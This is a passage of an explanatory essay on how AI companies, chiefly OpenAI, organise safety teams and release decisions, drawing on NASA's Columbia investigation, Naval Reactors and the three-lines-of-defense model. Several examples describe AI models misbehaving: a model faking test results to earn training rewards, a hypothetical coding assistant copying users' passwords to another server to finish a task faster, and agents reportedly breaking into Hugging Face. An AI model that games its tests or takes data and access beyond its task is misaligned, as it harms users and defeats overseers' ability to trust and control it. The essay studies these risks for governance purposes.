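| Attorneys general's conditions | No | Yes: the Safety and Security Committee and its chair | Not among the main conditions | No fixed standard, but the committee can halt a release |
| SB 53 | No | No, but the company must describe its internal governance | Yes | A report for each new model, and reports of serious incidents |
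| EU code, safety chapter | No | Yes: specific executives and an oversight body | Goes to the EU's AI Office; the public may get only a summary | A risk report for each model, showing that the risks are acceptable |

### Which steps need a particular team?

None of these steps depended on the Mission Alignment team. It had no known role in testing models, reviewing safeguards or advising on releases, and OpenAI's outside obligations don't mention such a team. Its closest connection to the procedure was explaining it, as when Joshua Achiam told the company's forum in October 2025 how the board's committee would work. Achiam's interest in dangers that existing safety rules miss could have influenced the framework's research categories, but there is no evidence that it did. Closing the team therefore probably didn't make it easier to release a dangerous model.

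Splitting up Preparedness would affect the start of the process, when the people who measure dangerous abilities decide what to test, how hard to push a model, and how to describe an unclear result. Everyone later in the process depends on those choices. If the testers had stopped at the public hacking test, the Safety Advisory Group would have had difficulty interpreting a perfect score that might have come from memory.

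OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that the company can still do this part well for a single danger. About a week after the Financial Times says the Preparedness team closed, the company concluded that the model might be Critical. This doesn't show much about the new arrangement, since the same specialists had presumably been preparing the tests for months, and cybersecurity still has its own leader. It is easier to neglect updating the framework, forecasting risks and developing tests for the research categories because these tasks, like the search for unknown unknowns, don't obviously belong to any one specialist.

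## Does safety work do better in a separate team or inside other teams?

When OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July 2026, Mark Chen said safety staff would have an earlier say in how the company builds its models. Critics answered that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a model. Older industries have argued about this for decades, and their experience suggests that safety specialists should work closely with engineers, but that someone whose budget and career don't depend on a launch should be able to stop it. A company can fail to do either with or without a separate safety team.

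### What each arrangement offers

Safety staff who work inside development teams find out about plans early. A researcher who sits beside the developers may hear in March that a model due in June will be able to run programs on a customer's computer, and can start designing tests for that. A separate team might not see the model until May.

Problems are also easier to fix early. If a model learns to fake its results because training rewards it for passing tests, developers can change the rewards during training. Afterward, the company may have to rely on filters that hide the habit or extra training that only partly removes it. Developers and safety staff can also share tools. If a team already saves a copy of the model every night and runs coding tests on it, adding a few safety tests takes little extra work and shows roughly when a bad habit appeared. Integration may also keep engineers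 looking for danger, which they can easily stop doing when they know another department checks for it.

A separate team is most useful when safety and speed conflict. Its leader hasn't promised anyone a launch date, so they have less reason to explain away a bad test result. A manager responsible for both research and safety can settle the conflict alone, and others may never learn there was one. If two people hold those jobs, they have to take their disagreement to a boss.

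A separate team can also have its own budget, which a research manager can't divert to other work in a busy month. Superalignment was isolated but never really had this independence, because management controlled its supply of chips.

Finally, a separate safety team can look at all the risks together, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible for them. A senator who wants to know why a company released a model with a known flaw can ask the head of safety. If safety work is spread across other teams, five managers might each be responsible for part of the answer.

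*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* argued that OpenAI's merger moved safety further from decisions about the pace of releases. Safety staff may have moved closer to decisions about training but further from decisions about release dates, so this contradicts Chen less than it seems to.

### A problem found a week before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a coding assistant next Monday. Today a tester finds that in 4 of 200 trials the model copied a user's passwords to another server because that was the quickest way to finish its task. The chief executive makes the final decision about releases, as at OpenAI.

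| | Safety staff inside the development team | Separate safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it | The developers, probably the same afternoon, then the head of research. The chief executive may hear only that the team is handling an issue | The head of safety, who tells the developers and can go straight to the chief executive |
| Who can delay the launch | The head of research. The tester can only ask | The chief executive, at the request of the head of safety, who can order a delay only if the company has granted that power |
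| Whose career is at stake | The tester's, because the tester's own manager promised the date, and the head of research's if the launch slips | The head of safety's, if the alarm turns out to be false, and the developers' if the launch slips |

Integration works better if the company can fix the problem quickly. The people who trained the model might need one day to find the cause, two to retrain the model and three to repeat the tests, which just fits into the week. A separate team might need another two days to hand over its test and persuade the developers that the result is real, which would make the fix too late.

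The situation is different if the fix only partly works. Suppose after six days the model still copies passwords in 1 of 200 trials. If it did the same in ordinary use and handled a million tasks a day, it would copy passwords 5,000 times a day. The head of research now has to cancel a promised launch because of a subordinate's test. He or she could easily decide that the trials were unrealistic, or that a filter will catch most cases. Someone can reach those conclusions honestly, but a person with no stake in the launch date would probably find them less convincing.

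A separate head of safety can make the opposite mistake, because someone who gets no credit for a good product loses little by asking to delay every release by another week. Executives may then start ignoring the requests.

OpenAI has delayed models even after merging safety with research. It paused work on GPT-6 Astra in August, and in October Talk 1200's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentioned a release that OpenAI had delayed over safety concerns, apparently that of GPT-6.1 Astra. It is unclear who asked for the second delay or whether anyone had to argue for it.

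### What investigators found at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

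NASA had safety offices, and safety staff belonged to the groups that discussed the foam during the flight. The board found that these staff were "largely silent". One reason was that the shuttle program bought services from the safety offices, so the people who checked the program depended on it for their jobs. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters at once, and so had to independently assess their own work. The program manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had only one person on staff for safety.

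After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office but didn't give its head that authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on other programs for its funding. Government auditors criticized this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA still hadn't changed it by 2003.

The board also found that nobody was responsible for assessing the risks together. From 2001, the shuttle program required its contractor, Boeing, to analyze dangers to the shuttle's subsystems but no longer to the shuttle as a whole. The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team raised the same worry.

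Engineers who were worried about the wing asked for pictures of it in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. The board thought the people who say an operation is safe should have to prove it. In the example of the coding assistant, the developers would then have to show that the model doesn't steal passwords, instead of the tester having to show that it will.

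The board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. This body would:

- own the technical requirements and be the only one that could waive them;
- decide what counts as an anomaly;
- check independently that a shuttle was ready to launch;
- get its money directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The aviation reporter Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." By that standard, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is too weak, and only the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board comes close.

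However, the Columbia report also found that NASA had separated system safety engineering from mainstream engineering, and that the safety engineers had too little influence on the shuttle's design. Chen could quote that finding in support of the merger. The board wanted safety experts to be involved in the engineering and to have independent authority over the result, and NASA had achieved neither.

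This evidence is limited because the investigators knew how the flight had ended, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. They also compared NASA with organizations they had picked for their good records. One was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets before the US Air Force launches them. The board reported a 2.9% chance of failure for those rockets and 14.6% for commercial ones, but the two groups may also have differed in their designs, budgets and payloads, so independent checks may not explain the whole gap.

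The aftermath is a reason not to expect too much from a new structure. An independent authority can refuse to approve a launch, but engineers still have to understand how the foam behaves. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that people inside NASA would resist its changes. The agency did create some independent engineering capacity, and a task group judged that it had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. According to btw.media, the shuttle Discovery lost another large piece of foam during its launch in July 2005. NASA stopped flying again to redesign the tank.

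### A program that didn't need a safety office

The best example of integration is Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. By 2003 the Navy had run them for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. NASA (2003) studied the program and concluded that safety was so much a part of its ordinary work that it didn't need a separate safety office.

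At Naval Reactors, a critical decision needed the consent of the program manager and every technical manager whose area it affected. If nobody objected, managers had to look for objections themselves. Staff had quick access to the director, who served for at least eight years and so could remember why each rule existed. OpenAI's Preparedness team, by contrast, had three heads in less than three years.

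Naval Reactors made safety part of engineering but kept the engineers independent of their customer, the fleet. It set the limits within which the fleet could run its reactors, and an admiral who wanted a submarine at sea sooner couldn't relax them. A comparable AI company would have safety experts throughout its research division, and the division would have no stake in when a model went on sale. OpenAI does have safety experts throughout its research division, at least on paper. Its researchers don't run sales, but they presumably want people to use what they have built, and so have some stake in when it is released.

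NASA picked the Naval Reactors program because it was already known for high reliability. Other organizations may have closed their safety offices, told everyone to be responsible for safety, and then had accidents. Naval Reactors also had much more time to learn. It had developed 27 reactor designs in 55 years, or about one every two years, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart.

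NASA's team still suggested strengthening independent safety analysis and giving independent safety organizations a larger role in critical decisions. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) had found both approaches in another Navy program, which prevents flooding in submarines. Managers there checked safety as part of their normal work, and a separate organization then verified that they had followed the requirements. Admiral Bowman, the head of Naval Reactors, described his very flat organization to a congressional committee. The committee's senior Democrat, Ralph Hall, still concluded that independent oversight had "an important role to play", SpaceNews reported.

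### Three lines of defense

Banks and many other companies try to combine the two approaches with a model called the three lines of defense. Jonas Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI company could use it:

1. **The people who build the product** manage its risks. At an AI lab these are the researchers who lead projects, their managers and, ultimately, the executive in charge of research or products.
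2. **Risk and legal specialists** help the builders and also challenge them. They write policies, supply expertise and check whether the safety measures work.
3. **Internal auditors** check the work of both groups and report to the board of directors. They are employees, but they don't answer to management for their findings.

With the coding assistant, the developers would have to fix the password problem. A risk specialist would ask whether 200 trials were enough and whether the fix worked. An auditor might find out months later that the company had repeatedly shortened its final tests, and would tell the board. The auditor probably wouldn't stop this launch, and people in other industries complain that internal audit comes in too late.

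Schuett thought internal auditors would be especially useful to directors, who work part-time and depend on executives for information. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the same problem. Outside evaluators such as METR can help, but they may lack context, and a company may not want to show them everything. Schuett therefore saw them as an addition to internal auditors rather than a replacement.

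At OpenAI, Chen's research organization is the first line of defense. The Safety Advisory Group and the safety teams under Mia Glaese do some of the work of the second line, though Glaese's senior job in research blurs the boundary between building models and challenging the people who build them. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI audits both lines and reports directly to the board's committee.

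Critics of the model say that risk specialists are often too close to the people making money and pick up their attitude to risk, and that the specialists know too little to challenge the experts. A company can't easily fix both faults at once, because specialists who spend more time with the developers learn more about the product but become less independent of them.

Another criticism is that several layers of checks give everyone a false sense of security. A developer may pass a doubtful result because the risk team will look at it, while the risk team assumes that the developer would have mentioned anything serious. Schuett argued that the model should make this less likely by assigning each risk to someone, but accepted that it depends on capable people who are willing to look for gaps. Schuett also didn't recommend a new safety team for every new danger, and warned that a separate AI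 risk team could make responsibility less clear at large technology companies, though a smaller lab might need one.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organization used it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence on internal auditing alone is slightly better. In one survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, the sample was small, and the study measured managers' perceptions rather than the number of accidents.

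### David Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, thought the company's problem was more fundamental than where it placed its safety staff. He had led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response.

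Robinson argued that this method guarantees occasional failures and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". One of his examples was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Engadget's Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a release.

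Redundancy means having several safeguards, each of which could prevent an accident if the others failed. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if the company designed all three around the same faulty test, an attack that gets past one may get past them all. A separate team that designs its own tests is one way to avoid this. The Columbia investigators cautioned that extra layers also make a system more complicated, which can cause new failures.

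OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. This doesn't answer Robinson's main point, because he was criticizing the method of improving safeguards after each problem. The company could defend that method with its familiar argument about learning from current systems. Trial and error works well when mistakes are small and people can undo them, as when an assistant gives a wrong recipe. An assistant that breaks into another company's servers does more serious harm, and even a single error would be unacceptable for the worst dangers in OpenAI's own framework.

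Engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave much better than anyone can predict what a new AI model will do, so planning alone would miss more problems with AI than with reactors. The Navy also learned from disasters. It began its program against flooding two months after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, and it limited how its submarines could operate until each had passed a new inspection. An AI company could similarly restrict a model after a serious incident until someone independent had checked it.

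Robinson's proposal fits both a separate safety team and safety staff placed inside other teams. Careful planning takes time, and reorganizing the safety staff doesn't provide that time if the company won't delay a launch.

### What other AI companies do

The experience of other AI companies doesn't clearly show which arrangement is better. In 2022 Schuett found no public sign that OpenAI or DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, used the three lines of defense. Google's parent, Alphabet, had internal auditors, but Schuett thought auditors at large technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society.

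Anthropic has a named Alignment Science team, which Jan Leike helps lead, so it has kept something closer to Superalignment than OpenAI has. But having a research team doesn't show who can stop a release, and outside evaluators have had as little time with some of Anthropic's models as with some of OpenAI's.

The outside checks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI tried in 2026 address how independent testing is, but they don't settle whether a company's own safety staff should work in a separate team or inside other teams.

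No study has yet linked an AI company's team structure to safer models. Researchers can't randomly assign companies to different structures, and only a few companies build the most advanced models. OpenAI has rearranged its safety teams several times since 2023, while its models changed enormously. Comparing incident counts wouldn't be fair either, because a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents.
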